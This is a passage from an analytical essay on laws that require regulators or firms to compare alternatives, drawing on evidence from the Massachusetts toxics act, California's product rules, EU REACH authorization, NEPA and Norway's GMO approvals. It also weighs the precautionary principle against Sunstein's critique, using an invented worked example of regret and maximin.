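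Neither column separates the act's effect from other causes, and one plant closure accounts for a large share of the fall in use. Styrolution, which used over a quarter of the 2007 total, stopped operating in the state in 2014. Without it, the 2007 figure would have been at most 594 million pounds, and the unadjusted fall at most 37% instead of 53%. The reporting threshold also exaggerates the fall, because any use below it counts as zero. In 2024, 13 facilities stopped reporting because their use had dropped below the threshold.

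MassDEP doesn't offer a control group, but national figures are a rough substitute. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2024) reports that toxic releases fell by 21% across the country in ten years. Over about the same period, unadjusted on-site releases in the Massachusetts data fell by between 35% and 39%, depending on whether the count starts in 2013 or 2012. The two datasets cover different chemicals and industries, so the gap is only suggestive. It is consistent with the act having had some effect, and with a good part of the decline having other causes.

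In a report on competitiveness, TURI (2026) writes that firms' motives differ with their industry, size and structure, but that the results are lower costs and stronger protection for workers and the public. TURI has an interest in the answer, since the act funds it. If the savings are real, the most likely reason firms needed a law to find them is that nobody in the firm had the job of looking. O'Brien's argument is strongest in that situation, and a duty to plan makes somebody responsible for looking, even without a duty to act.

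### California: the analysis comes product by product

California adopted a more demanding duty. A 2008 statute told the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control to identify harmful chemicals in consumer products, set up a process for evaluating alternatives and decide how to respond. The rules were due to start in January 2011, but the department postponed them after late changes to the draft drew objections, including from legislators behind the statute. Critics complained that the new draft would make the state prove a chemical harmful before regulating it.

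The Safer Consumer Products regulations took effect in 2013. The department lists a product together with the chemical that makes it a concern, and the manufacturer then analyses alternatives in two stages. In the first, it identifies what the chemical does in the product, finds possible replacements and screens out the unpromising ones. In the second, it compares the remaining options in depth, including their life-cycle effects and costs, and proposes what to do. The department's response can range from asking for more information to banning sales.

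California's law combines a duty to look for alternatives, like the one in Massachusetts, with a power for the regulator to act on what the manufacturer finds. The first listing, for children's foam sleeping products containing certain flame retardants, took effect only in 2017, nine years after the statute was passed. Because the program has moved slowly, one product at a time, there is much less to measure than in Massachusetts.

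The number of completed analyses would also be a poor measure of success. A manufacturer can avoid the analysis by taking the chemical out of the product, so a low number could mean that the rules work well. It could also mean that the department lists few products. To tell which, someone would have to track the products themselves, including similar products that the department never listed.

### REACH: what happens after a substance is listed

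ECHA's 2021 study comes closest to a proper test of any of these laws. It used Swedish data because Sweden keeps a register of the chemicals that firms make there or import. The data covered 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. By 2016, all 97 were on REACH's candidate list, and 36 had moved on to the authorization list.

ECHA compared those 36 with a weighted mixture of the substances that had not moved, choosing the weights so that the mixture's volumes followed those of the 36 before the move. It treated any later gap as the effect of listing. The average gap was −0.528 on a logarithmic scale, which means that volumes were about 41% lower than they would otherwise have been (1 − e^(−0.528) ≈ 0.41).

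The 90% confidence interval runs from 3% to 64%, so listing very probably reduced volumes, but perhaps only slightly. As a check, ECHA reran the analysis as though each listing had come three years earlier. It found no effect in those years, which makes it less likely that use of the 36 substances was already declining.

The other substances were candidates for the same treatment, so comparing against them could bias the estimate in either direction. Their users may have been cutting back as well, in which case 41% understates what the whole procedure achieved. But if some firms replaced a listed substance with a close relative that was still only a candidate, the relative's volume would rise and the estimate would be too high. The data don't show what firms used instead, and they don't cover finished goods from abroad. ECHA acknowledges that Swedish consumers may have kept buying products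 made elsewhere with the same substances. ECHA also helps to run the system it was evaluating, though it was open about these limits.

Its second analysis, of industrial releases to wastewater across Europe, gave less clear results. Releases of the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane fell by about 66% between 2011 and 2017 relative to a mixture of five other pollutants. The fall began in the year before the substance joined the candidate list, so firms may have anticipated the listing, or something else may have caused the fall. ECHA judged the results for two other groups of chemicals too unreliable to support a causal claim, although one group showed an apparent fall of 74%.

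#### Applications that never came

Simpler counts also suggest that firms moved away from listed substances. ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) records that the application deadline had passed for 43 substances by December 2020, and that nobody had applied to keep using 15 of them. One of the 15 was n-propyl bromide, the solvent that had damaged workers' nerves.

The missing applications are weaker evidence of substitution than ECHA claims when it calls them "a clear indication that substitution has taken place". ECHA acknowledges in the same report that some uses may have ceased. Some switches also began before the listing. Detergent makers had begun to replace sodium perborate, a bleaching agent, before the Commission put it on the authorization list in 2020, so the listing at most completed that switch.

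The original applications for the first 24 authorized uses to approach their expiry dates covered 19,168 tonnes a year. Nobody applied to renew 16 of these uses, and the volume requested for the other eight fell to 587 tonnes. ECHA reports this as a 97% reduction. But the starting figure is the amount that firms asked permission to use, which may be more than they actually used, and a firm that closed or moved production abroad would also count as a reduction. Of the 270 uses that the committees had considered by the end of 2020, 64 came from applicants who already had an alternative in prospect and only wanted time to put it in place.

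ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* surveyed industry associations and more than 80 companies, many of which REACH had already affected. According to *ECHA*, a summary in Speciality Chemicals Magazine, 19% of the companies named restriction as their main reason for substituting, and 15% named authorisation. These answers are recollections, and only about a third of the companies gave either reason, even though the sample had more experience of REACH than usual.

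A follow-up question, with 48 answers, asked when authorization had prompted firms to start.

| Stage at which firms decided to substitute | Share |
|---|---|
| Early screening by regulators | 10% |
| Candidate listing | 25% |
| Recommendation for the authorization list | 21% |
| Authorization listing | 27% |
| Application for authorization | 17% |

ECHA says that about 65% of firms began after the substance was on the authorization list, but its own breakdown gives 44%. The figure reaches 65% only if it includes firms that started when ECHA recommended the listing. More than half therefore began before the ban had a date.

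The glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, are the clearest single case. They used arsenic trioxide, which causes cancer, and after it was listed in 2012 they had until May 2015 to stop using it or get permission. The Italian government set up a research programme, which found a workable substitute based on antimony trioxide. Some firms switched, and others stopped making the kind of glass that needed arsenic. The average concentration of arsenic in the island's air fell by 98%, from 200 to 4 nanograms per cubic metre, below the EU target of 6.

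The evidence here concerns the air people breathed, not reported tonnages. It is still only one case, which ECHA chose as a success, and antimony trioxide is itself a suspected carcinogen. But a fall of this size in one place, with a known source and deadline, is hard to attribute to a general trend.

#### Applications that did come

Firms that applied usually got a favourable opinion. By December 2020 ECHA had received 213 applications covering 340 uses, and its committees had recommended authorizing every one they had assessed. ECHA's management board had already acknowledged that such a record left the process "open to criticism". In one case, the committees considered that suitable alternatives to coal tar pitch in clay targets for sports shooting were readily available, but they only declined to recommend a period of authorization.

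The committees recommended shorter periods than applicants wanted, averaging 8.8 years rather than 11.5, and proposed extra conditions in about half their opinions. They also cut applicants' estimates of the annual benefits of continuing to use carcinogens from €41.4 billion to €8.7 billion. On the committees' worst-case assumptions, these uses would cause 124 fatal cancers a year.

The European Commission does refuse some applications for authorization. Its *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) lists the outcome of each application up to March 2026. According to CDX Regulatory News, the applications that firms withdrew or the Commission refused include some for lead chromate compounds and for certain uses of chromium trioxide. The Commission's list also shows that it extended many chromium authorizations to July 2030 in a single decision, so an authorization can continue past its original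 expiry date.

An application costs close to €200,000 per use on average, based on 84 replies (a 40% response rate). Official fees made up about a quarter of the cost, the applicant's own staff about a third, and consultants and other services the rest. That is modest for a large manufacturer seeking a decade of continued production, but a firm using a few kilograms of a substance might well find it cheaper to switch.

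The Commission's delays reduce the pressure to change, because applicants can usually carry on as before while they wait for a decision. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare a draft decision that the law requires within three months.

The Commission replied that it had prepared more than 90 decisions in 2024, compared with 10 to 20 a year when the system began, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions on authorisation*. The Ombudsman had suggested refusing applications that failed to show that the conditions were met. The Commission objected that swift refusals "would certainly end up in legal challenges". That may be true, but Sweden and the European Parliament had already won legal challenges against its approvals.

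The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, thinks the system has largely failed. EEB's *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026) complains that authorizations are granted "quasi-automatically" and that the authorization list has only 59 entries, when the plan was for 1,400. The second complaint is more serious, because even if listing a substance cuts its use by 41%, a system that lists so few will not affect most hazardous chemicals.

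### NEPA: years and pages, but few outcomes

The available statistics on NEPA mostly measure the paperwork. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026) cites the latest CEQ figures, in which the median time to complete an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2024 was under three years. The average in another survey is about four years, raised by a few projects that take 15 years or more. In 2023 Congress set page limits and a two-year deadline that courts can enforce. Length is a burden in large cases. The statement for the Uinta Basin railway ran to 600 pages, with 3,000 more of supporting analysis.

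It is harder to say how much of this time is delay caused by NEPA. A large mine or railway would need years of design, financing and other permits under any law, and some of that work goes on while the agency writes its review. Blaming NEPA for the whole period would be the same error as crediting the Massachusetts act with the whole fall in toxic use.

Thomas and colleagues, four lawyers who want faster reviews, also cite a Breakthrough Institute study finding that litigation adds an average of 4.2 years to challenged projects. The study covered cases that reached the appeals courts, so its average doesn't describe the typical project. Opponents file over 100 NEPA suits a year, challenging a tiny fraction of the federal actions the statute covers. Most actions under the statute are minor, but large projects are much more likely to end up in court.

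The fear of lawsuits may have more effect than the lawsuits themselves. An agency that expects a challenge has a reason to study everything, and some developers may never propose a project at all. The Supreme Court made this argument in *Seven County*, and an appeals court judge wrote soon afterwards that environmental groups "do not need to win their lawsuits" because delay alone can defeat a project. This is plausible, but the support cited here is judicial opinion rather than empirical research, and nobody can count the projects that developers never proposed.

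In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) replies that weakening NEPA shifts the costs of development to other people rather than removing them. Her main historical example is the 1969 spill of more than three million gallons of oil off Santa Barbara, which happened before NEPA took effect. The federal government had let an oil company drill with 239 feet of protective casing instead of the required 300. Residents had objected to drilling for years but had no legal means of making officials respond.

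NEPA would have required the government to describe the danger but not to refuse the waiver, so the example supports a duty to disclose more than it supports the claim that disclosure prevents spills. Still, review will always seem to have no benefits if the years of waiting are counted and the accidents avoided are not.

None of these timing figures measure how often an agency ends up choosing something other than what it first proposed, which would bear most directly on alternatives. A researcher could compare the first published proposal with the final decision in a sample of cases. This would miss some of the law's influence, since an agency that knows it must publish a comparison may drop its worst idea before anyone outside sees it. It would also count changes unrelated to the comparison, such as those caused by a budget cut. The Supreme Court's expectation that publication would influence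 officials remains largely untested.

### What the more effective duties share

The case that these duties changed what firms do is strongest for the Massachusetts law and REACH. No study has compared versions of these laws that differ in only one feature, so any explanation of why they worked is an inference.

| | Massachusetts | REACH authorization | NEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the duty | Use of a listed chemical | Use of a listed chemical | A federal project with significant effects |
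| Deadline | A new plan every two years | A date for the ban | Two years to finish the statement, since 2023 |
| Help in finding alternatives | Advice, grants and testing | None as part of authorization, though Italy supplied it on Murano | None for the applicant |
| Who must prove the case | Nobody, because the firm may do as it likes | The applicant | Mainly opponents |

Listing looks important because managers learn which chemical is the problem and suppliers of alternatives learn where they may find customers. The Swedish result is direct evidence that moving a substance to a stricter list matters, and the survey suggests that some firms react even earlier. NEPA has no equivalent list, and each agency starts afresh each time with a project that somebody already wants to build.

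A strict burden of proof may matter less than its prominence in the law suggests. The Swedish data end in 2016, three years before the first court ruling on how much an applicant must prove. ECHA's committees were then recommending approval of every application, so refusals can hardly explain the fall. More likely explanations are the cost of applying, uncertainty about the outcome, and customers' reluctance to depend on a chemical with a sunset date. If so, routine approval could weaken the effect over time, as firms learn that they can usually keep using a chemical by completing the paperwork.

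Technical help seems to matter most where a workable option exists but each firm is too small to test it. Murano had a named chemical, a deadline and public research, and it is impossible to say which of them caused the change. Massachusetts offered help without threatening a ban. If the act caused even half of the fall there, firms don't always need such a threat to change.

The contrast with NEPA may come from the kinds of decisions involved rather than from the laws. A factory that buys solvent every month can switch to another, while building a dam or a runway is a single decision that an agency or company has usually spent years preparing. Chemical use may therefore be easier to change, and it is certainly easier to count.

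All these totals can mislead because they cover only listed chemicals. When factories replaced trichloroethylene with n-propyl bromide in the 1990s, a regulator who tracked only trichloroethylene would have recorded a success, even though n-propyl bromide is also toxic.

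## Does comparing options answer the objection that precaution blocks everything?

The switch from trichloroethylene to n-propyl bromide illustrates a problem that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees in precaution generally. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he calls the precautionary principle incoherent because there are risks on all sides of a decision and precautions create dangers of their own. He had set out the argument in detail in an earlier article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

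### Why strong precaution seems to forbid everything

Sunstein objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle, not to weak ones such as the Rio Declaration's. Under the strong version, governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A regulator must therefore restrict a new activity that might do harm. But the restriction might do harm too, so the same rule forbids it. Sunstein concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

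A regulator who requires longer testing of a new drug protects patients from its side effects, but some patients may die while they wait for it. A ban can also push people towards a dangerous substitute. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products, a court objected that many of the likely replacements could also cause cancer.

Even the cost of a rule may be a risk to health. Some economists think expensive regulation causes deaths by making people poorer, and Sunstein cites an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million spent. At that rate, a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that cost $200 million a year would cause about 28 deaths a year. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112. Sunstein doesn't endorse the figure and says the whole effect is disputed. But a regulator who acts on speculative evidence about arsenic can't ignore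 speculative evidence that the rule's cost would cause deaths.

*Risk versus Risk*, a 1995 collection edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, makes the related point that reducing one risk often raises another. Graham and Wiener reach a less drastic conclusion than Sunstein, which is that decision makers should weigh the two risks against each other. Wiener later recommended looking for "risk-superior moves", which reduce overall risk. Alternatives assessors do something similar.

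Precaution can also have good side effects. Sunstein acknowledges this in a note citing Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, who argued that analysts of risk trade-offs tend to overlook such benefits. A factory that switches to water-based cleaning to protect its workers also stops releasing solvent vapour into the neighbourhood. Counting only the harmful side effects makes precaution look worse than it is.

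Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, calls it a caricature to say that the principle requires banning a technology outright, because none of the legal texts he studied goes that far. But the strong version that Sunstein criticizes has had at least one public advocate. He quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that a risky activity should not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur.

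Some lawyers still defend the strong version. Sachs (2011) uses the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals statute, to argue that strong precaution is not a "vague abstraction". That answers critics who think the principle is too vague to apply, but not Sunstein, because a clear law can still ignore the harm caused by a refusal.

### Ranking options instead of forbidding them

Every option might do some harm, so a regulator that rejected options on that basis would reject all of them. Ranking the options by how much harm they do, with taking no action as one of them, can give the regulator a reason to choose one over another.

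In *Precaution*, Luján and Todt (2011) call the view behind this reply the "technology selection" interpretation of the precautionary principle, and find it mainly among environmentalists. They cite O'Brien's argument that precaution would be much the same as risk assessment without an analysis of alternatives.

Sunstein would probably accept most of this. He ends his article by asking regulators to consider the adverse effects of inaction, of regulation "and everything in between". He also says that the principle, once amended to avoid paralysis, looks much like ordinary weighing of benefits and costs. He is right that ranking options involves weighing. But alternatives assessment also requires the assessor to search for options. An analyst can weigh costs and benefits carefully and still consider only a proposal and the status quo.

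Sunstein argues that a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, so precaution counts against both. In a footnote, he grants that a country could sensibly replace both with options such as solar power, but says these have problems of feasibility and expense. An alternatives assessor would compare those options in full. They might still turn out worse, but the argument that precaution blocks everything depends on leaving them out.

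The philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution as a rule for choosing between policies. His *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) responds to a dilemma, which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* summarizes as the claim that a weak version of the principle is empty and a strong version refutes itself. Steel answers with a consistency requirement. A regulator may not use a version of the principle to justify a precaution if that same version also counts against the precaution.

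Steel's preferred version of the precautionary principle, quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), is that an activity should be "phased out or significantly restricted" if it could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Expense alone doesn't disqualify a restriction. But if the restriction could plausibly cause a catastrophe too, the regulator has to find another precaution or use a different version of the rule. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the less costly ones.

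Andy Stirling, a science policy specialist at the University of Sussex, spoke at the Vienna conference whose papers Freytag and colleagues published. He argues that a single risk estimate makes sense only when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Often they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, disagree about which outcomes matter, or haven't thought of some outcomes. Experts can then reach different answers from different reasonable assumptions. Stirling therefore recommends that they appraise several options, including their benefits, and show how the ranking changes with the assumptions. This may not produce a single winner, but it can identify an option that does fairly well under most assumptions.

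### An illustrative example

In an example with invented figures, a regulator is considering a new technology that would cause between 1 and 9 deaths a year. The existing technology does the same job and causes between 6 and 8. A third option, which nobody has proposed, would cause between 2 and 4. Nobody knows how likely each value within a range is.

Suppose the regulator refuses any new technology that could cause more than 5 deaths a year. The new technology fails this test, so the existing one stays in use and kills 6 to 8 people a year. The existing one would break the limit even in its best case, but the regulator never applied the limit to it. Applying the limit to both would forbid both, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

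The limit also fails Steel's test, because refusing the new technology leaves in place an existing one whose harm exceeds the same limit. Raising the limit to 8.5 deaths would make the rule consistent, since the existing technology would pass and the new one would not. But the new technology might still turn out to be much safer, so a consistent rule can lead to a poor choice.

Adding the third option changes the decision. It causes at most 4 deaths, while the existing technology causes at least 6, so the regulator can tell that the third option is better without knowing any probabilities. The new technology is harder to compare with the third option because it could be slightly safer or far more dangerous.

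A regulator can compare the options by regret, the number of deaths that picking the best option would have avoided. If the ranges vary independently, regret is largest when the chosen option turns out as badly as possible and another turns out as well as possible. The largest regret is 9 − 2 = 7 deaths for the new technology, 8 − 1 = 7 for the existing one, and 4 − 1 = 3 for the third option. A regulator who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible therefore chooses the third option.

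The third option also has the least bad worst case. Choosing on that basis is called maximin, or minimax when the outcomes are losses. *Laws of Fear* describes it as appealing under uncertainty, particularly when some outcomes are extremely bad. In an earlier article, Sunstein warns that it can divert attention to risks that are merely poorly understood, because a wide range of estimates tends to include a bad worst case.

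So far the example has left out cost. Suppose the third option costs $45 million a year more than either of the others, and the regulator values each death avoided at $5 million. Sunstein cites a study suggesting that individuals will pay about that much to save a statistical life. The table adds the extra cost to the value of the deaths.

| Option | Deaths a year | Largest regret in deaths | Total yearly loss | Largest regret in money |
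|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | 1–9 | 7 | $5–45 million | $15 million |
| Existing technology | 6–8 | 7 | $30–40 million | $35 million |
| Third option | 2–4 | 3 | $55–65 million | $60 million |

The third option now has the largest regret, and the new technology, which exceeded the worst-case limit, has the smallest. A regulator who looks only at the worst case would keep the existing technology, because it loses at most $40 million.

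The result depends heavily on the value placed on avoiding a death. At $25 million, the third option is again better than the existing one throughout its range, and its largest regret is $120 million, compared with $130 million for the new technology. von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, notes that EU guidelines give health precedence over economic concerns, so an EU regulator might choose the third option despite its cost. Sunstein objects that a tiny improvement in health can't justify an enormous expense. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, an essay on *Laws of Fear*, accepts that his critique of precaution has merit but finds that his proposals don't solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis.

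### What a ranking cannot settle

Nobody can list every option, but defenders of alternatives assessment can reply that a regulator only needs to find a better option, not the best one. In the example without costs, the third option is better than the existing technology regardless of what other options exist.

This reply is less convincing when no option is clearly better than another. If the third option is removed, the new technology's largest regret falls from 7 deaths to 3, while the existing technology's stays at 7. The new technology then looks clearly preferable, although nothing about either has changed. Whoever writes the list can influence the choice between two options by including or leaving out a third.

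Sometimes there is no good third option. Von Schomberg notes that alternative products existed when governments banned ozone-depleting substances, but that dealing with climate change means changing entrenched practices. A regulator with only the first two options can still choose, but the choice depends on the decision rule. Limiting the worst case favours the existing technology, which would cause at most 8 deaths compared with 9 for the new one, while limiting regret favours the new technology.

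A comparison also needs evidence on every option, and there is often least evidence about a new one. Advocates of Ashford's technology options analysis think regulators ask for the wrong evidence. Luján and Todt report that these advocates consider studying each suspect chemical's toxicity slow, expensive and rarely conclusive, and think the effort should go into finding inherently safer alternatives. Rough evidence can also be enough for a comparison, as long as the estimated ranges for the options don't overlap.

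But rough evidence can lead to the wrong choice if the range is wrong. If the third option could cause up to 10 deaths, its largest regret is 9 and it becomes the worst choice by that measure. Sunstein similarly criticises Wiener's risk-superior moves because regulators sometimes lack the information to identify them. Stirling's approach makes such gaps visible, and he favours options that people can reverse if they prove harmful. An assessor still can't include a hazard in the range if nobody has thought of it.

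The example is also unusually simple because deaths are the only harm. If the third option would also destroy a wetland, it would no longer be better than the existing technology in every respect, and the regulator would have to decide how many prevented deaths would justify losing the wetland. Defenders can reply that any method requires this decision, and that a comparison at least makes it public. Von Schomberg holds that precaution involves value judgments at every stage, beginning with how much protection a society wants. Science alone can't determine how much warming is unacceptable, for instance.

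Making the judgment public doesn't make it easier. A comparison can rule out an option that is worse than another in every respect, but it can't rank the rest when people disagree about what matters or have no settled view. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) examines formal difficulties that arise in such cases for the version of precaution that puts avoiding catastrophe first, even when that means giving up large benefits. A regulator who adds that rule to a ranking may therefore bring the difficulties back.

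Finally, the existing technology stays in use while assessors search for options. They can at least estimate the harm from this delay. In the example, spending a year looking for a fourth option before adopting the third leads to between 2 and 6 additional deaths. Even if the fourth option caused no deaths, it would need between six months and three years to make up for them.

A regulator can reduce this problem by adopting the best option found so far and continuing to look. Applegate argues that a precautionary decision is tentative by nature and should be reconsidered after more research. Sunstein describes planning experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which successful participants took small, reversible steps or considered all the effects at once. But a firm that has just bought equipment for one option will resist replacing it two years later, so a provisional choice can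 easily become permanent. Firms that profit from the existing technology, by contrast, have an incentive to prolong the search by suggesting more options.

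## How has the duty been applied to genetic engineering, energy and automated decisions?

A manufacturer replacing a solvent knows what the solvent does and can test substitutes. Regulators of a new technology often have neither advantage, because its uses may still be changing and its alternatives may be untried. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a further problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms have built plants and users have reorganized their work around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

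Comparing options helps with half of the dilemma, because an assessor can list other ways to serve a purpose before anyone has measured the harm from the first one. But ranking the options takes evidence, and while the assessor waits for it, investment may go to the leading option and leave the others undeveloped.

In *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency, an EU body, studied 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos and the petrol additive MTBE. One of the report's twelve lessons is to appraise a range of ways to meet a need besides the one proposed, and to favour diverse and adaptable technologies because they limit the damage from surprises. If a country meets a need in three ways and one proves harmful, it can expand the other two. The agency mostly chose cases in which the warnings had proved right, so the histories can't show how often following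 the same policy would have meant spending money to prevent harms that would never have occurred.

The agency later identified a problem with fast-moving technologies, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. By the time researchers have clear evidence of harm, the developer has modified the product and can again claim that it is safe.

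### What counts as an alternative to a modified plant

Norwegian authorities have approved cut carnations, a vaccine for Arctic foxes, a field trial of a disease-resistant potato and an oil for fish feed, all based on genetic engineering. These cases come from Bioteknologirådet's *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026), a review of the rules by Norway's official biotechnology advisory board. A useful comparison with alternatives has to start from what each product is for, not from genetic engineering as a whole, because the carnation competes with other carnations and the vaccine with other ways of protecting foxes.

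The EU bases its approvals on the risks of the organism itself. Most modified products fall under a 2003 regulation on food and feed, while a 2001 directive covers live organisms outside the food chain, such as cut flowers. Risk assessors compare the modified plant with a similar unmodified one, called the comparator. For two purple carnations, the comparator was a variety named Cerise west pearl, according to Bioteknologirådet's *BSE vurdering av lilla nellik Moonvelvet og Moonberry* (2024).

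The comparator is the same maize without the insect protection, so it can show whether the modification adds a risk but not whether a farmer could protect maize from insects in some better way.

Since 2015, EU governments have also been able to ban growing an approved crop, but not importing it, for reasons unrelated to its risk. By February 2026, the EU had approved 89 modified products for food and feed, but its farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, mainly in Spain.

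Norway is outside the EU, but the European Economic Area agreement binds it to the 2001 directive, with an exception that lets it refuse products the EU has approved. Norway also has its own law, the *Gene Technology Act* (1993), which the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment publishes in English. Under section 10, officials may approve a release only if there is no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development.

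The wording leaves open whether a product's social benefit can make up for a small risk, or whether a lack of benefit can only count against it. In *Sustainability, Benefit to the Community and Ethics* (2009), the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (Bioteknologirådet) takes "no risk" to mean a low risk. It argues that a large enough benefit can outweigh a low risk, and that a lack of benefit can be reason enough to refuse a product.

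The Norwegian government's regulations on impact assessment turn these criteria into a checklist. Applicants should consider whether the product is needed, whether it is significantly better than similar products already on sale, and whether there are "alternatives that are more suitable than this product" for solving the social problem in question. Under ethics, they should identify the alternatives, who would gain or lose from each, and how to put the best one into practice.

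The board based its approach to social benefit partly on how Norway approved new antibiotics. The medicines agency checked that a drug worked and had acceptable side effects, but it also considered what else could solve the same problem and what would happen if using the drug made bacteria more resistant.

The Act's clearest duty to look for alternatives concerns animal cloning. Anyone seeking an exemption from the cloning ban must review existing alternative methods and describe them in the application. Applicants who want to sell a modified crop need to describe its social effects only "to the extent necessary and practicable".

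### How Norway compared the options

In June 2017 the Norwegian government ruled on several products that the EU had already authorized, and the Ministry of Climate and Environment published the reasons in *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition* (2017). The products included maize line 1507, three lines of oilseed rape and five carnations with altered petal colours. The maize and rape were for animal feed and industrial processing, not for growing in Norway. Both tolerate glufosinate ammonium, a herbicide that Norway had withdrawn from its market in 2008 because it harmed health and the environment.

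The ministry recommended banning the genetically engineered oilseed rape because of the environmental risk. Norway imports between 7,500 and 10,000 tonnes of whole rapeseed a year, and up to a quarter of the shipments go on to other feed plants, typically in containers that aren't fully leakproof. Spilled seeds can survive in soil for years, and the plants can cross with wild relatives. The government's scientific advisers rated such spread as very unlikely.

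The Norwegian Environment Agency, which advised the ministry, also compared the modified oilseed rape with other varieties. It found no demand for the modified lines in Norway and no trait that made them better suited to Norwegian consumers. It judged that the social cost of preventing spills and keeping the crops separate would outweigh the benefits. The ministry based its decision on the risk, but the comparison made the decision easier to defend, because even a small risk is hard to justify if an existing product does the same job without it.

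The maize was a harder case because the ministry and the agency agreed that importing it would not increase the risk in Norway. The agency recommended allowing it, but the ministry banned it on ethical grounds, mainly because many Norwegians objected to buying a crop that farmers abroad had grown with a herbicide Norway considered too harmful to use. The ministry added that the maize had no special benefit for Norwegian users and that it knew of nobody in Norway who wanted it.

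This is an incomplete alternatives assessment. The ministry considered how farmers grow line 1507 but not how they grow the maize that Norwegian feed makers buy instead. Farmers may use other harmful herbicides on that maize. The ministry did consider labelling as an alternative to a ban, but rejected it because the main opponents of modified food did not think consumer choice was enough.

The advisory board, then called Bioteknologinemnda, came closer to comparing farming methods in an opinion on 27 applications for modified maize. Fifteen of its 19 members advised refusal, partly because weeds develop resistance to the herbicides faster than they do under alternative production methods.

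The ministry did not object to the five carnations, even though a cut flower in a new colour does little to solve a social problem and other carnations are easy to buy. In these decisions, the lack of a special need counted against a product only when there was also a risk or an ethical objection.

### What the Norwegian test has produced

Applicants have rarely supplied enough evidence for a proper comparison. In 2009 the board found surprisingly little about social benefit in their applications, and thought applicants were tailoring them to the EU's requirements. *GMO Assessment in Norway as Compared to EU Procedures* (2012) describes the information on social utility as scarce and unsubstantiated, and the board was still reporting the problem in 2026. Applicants have complained that the questions are general and hard to answer with evidence. A company that already has EU approval also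 has little reason to pay for extra studies to enter one small market.

Norway has only once based a ban solely on its additional criteria (sustainability, social benefit and ethics), for maize 1507, and they have never been the deciding reason for an approval. Ten of the board's 15 members now want to abolish them. They argue that EU rules already require a thorough risk assessment, and that in practice Norway's criteria can block a product the EU has approved but can't allow one it has rejected. The other five want to keep the criteria because they allow democratic control over more than risk and protect Norway's vulnerable ecosystems and small-scale farming. A committee that reported to the Norwegian government in 2023 had unanimously supported assessing all three.

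The majority has identified a real weakness. A fair comparison should be able to favour a new technology as well as count against it. The modified potato resists late blight, the most severe potato disease in Norway, which growers commonly control by spraying fungicide. *No hazards identified in a field trial with late blight-resistant potato* (2025), by VKM, the country's scientific committee for food and the environment, reports no hazards in the proposed trial. An assessor who compared the potato with repeated spraying might well have preferred the potato.

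The Environment Agency approved the trial in March 2026, the first field trial of a modified organism to be approved in the Act's 33 years. But an amendment in October 2025 had exempted field trials from the assessment of social benefit, sustainability and ethics. Norway can decide national applications like this one without being bound by an EU ruling, so they were among the few cases in which it could have used those criteria in a product's favour. The exemption simplified approval, but it also removed the comparison from the cases where it could most have helped the new technology.

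The board attributes the scarcity of modified products in Norway only partly to the criteria. Few firms have applied, and the ministry reported in 2017 that feed producers and large retailers were avoiding modified ingredients anyway. Norway has approved only one modified product for food or feed, the rapeseed oil for fish feed. The oil did not have to pass the social-benefit test because processed products fall under a different law, but as far as the board knows, no feed producer has used it.

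Other parts of the Act address the Collingridge dilemma more directly. Releases normally happen in steps, with field tests before a product goes on sale, and a first approval for sale lasts at most ten years. Officials can also change or withdraw an approval if "new technology makes it possible to reduce the risk" of harm. They can therefore still consider a better alternative that is invented after the original decision.

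### Energy and the cost of refusing an option

People still need electricity if a government rejects one way of producing it. Like Sunstein, the OECD points out that rejecting a low-carbon source often means using a higher-carbon one, which has its own safety and environmental risks. It therefore wants governments to compare the total risks and benefits of the options instead of focusing on the worst accident one of them could cause.

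Its main example is the EU's debate over whether to classify nuclear power as environmentally sustainable. The European Commission's research centre concluded that operators could prevent or avoid all potentially harmful effects of nuclear power's life cycle on health and the environment. According to the OECD, the policy debate still often focuses on the consequences of an extreme accident.

The comparison depends on what would replace the nuclear plant. An assessor would have to work out which replacement is likely in a given country, how much it would cost and how long it would take to build.

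The OECD also cites the weedkiller glyphosate to show that precaution doesn't always lead to a ban. Farmers who stop using it may till the soil more or use other chemicals, and some of these alternatives may do more environmental damage. But EU assessors had also found no clear health risk from glyphosate, so it is hard to tell how much the comparison with alternatives affected the decision not to ban it.

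To illustrate decisions about new technologies, the OECD imagines a modern regulator asked to approve the first steam engine. A regulator who knew about global warming might refuse, and so give up the material and social gains of industrialization. The OECD suggests less drastic options, such as allowing the engine with periodic reviews or starting with small pilots.

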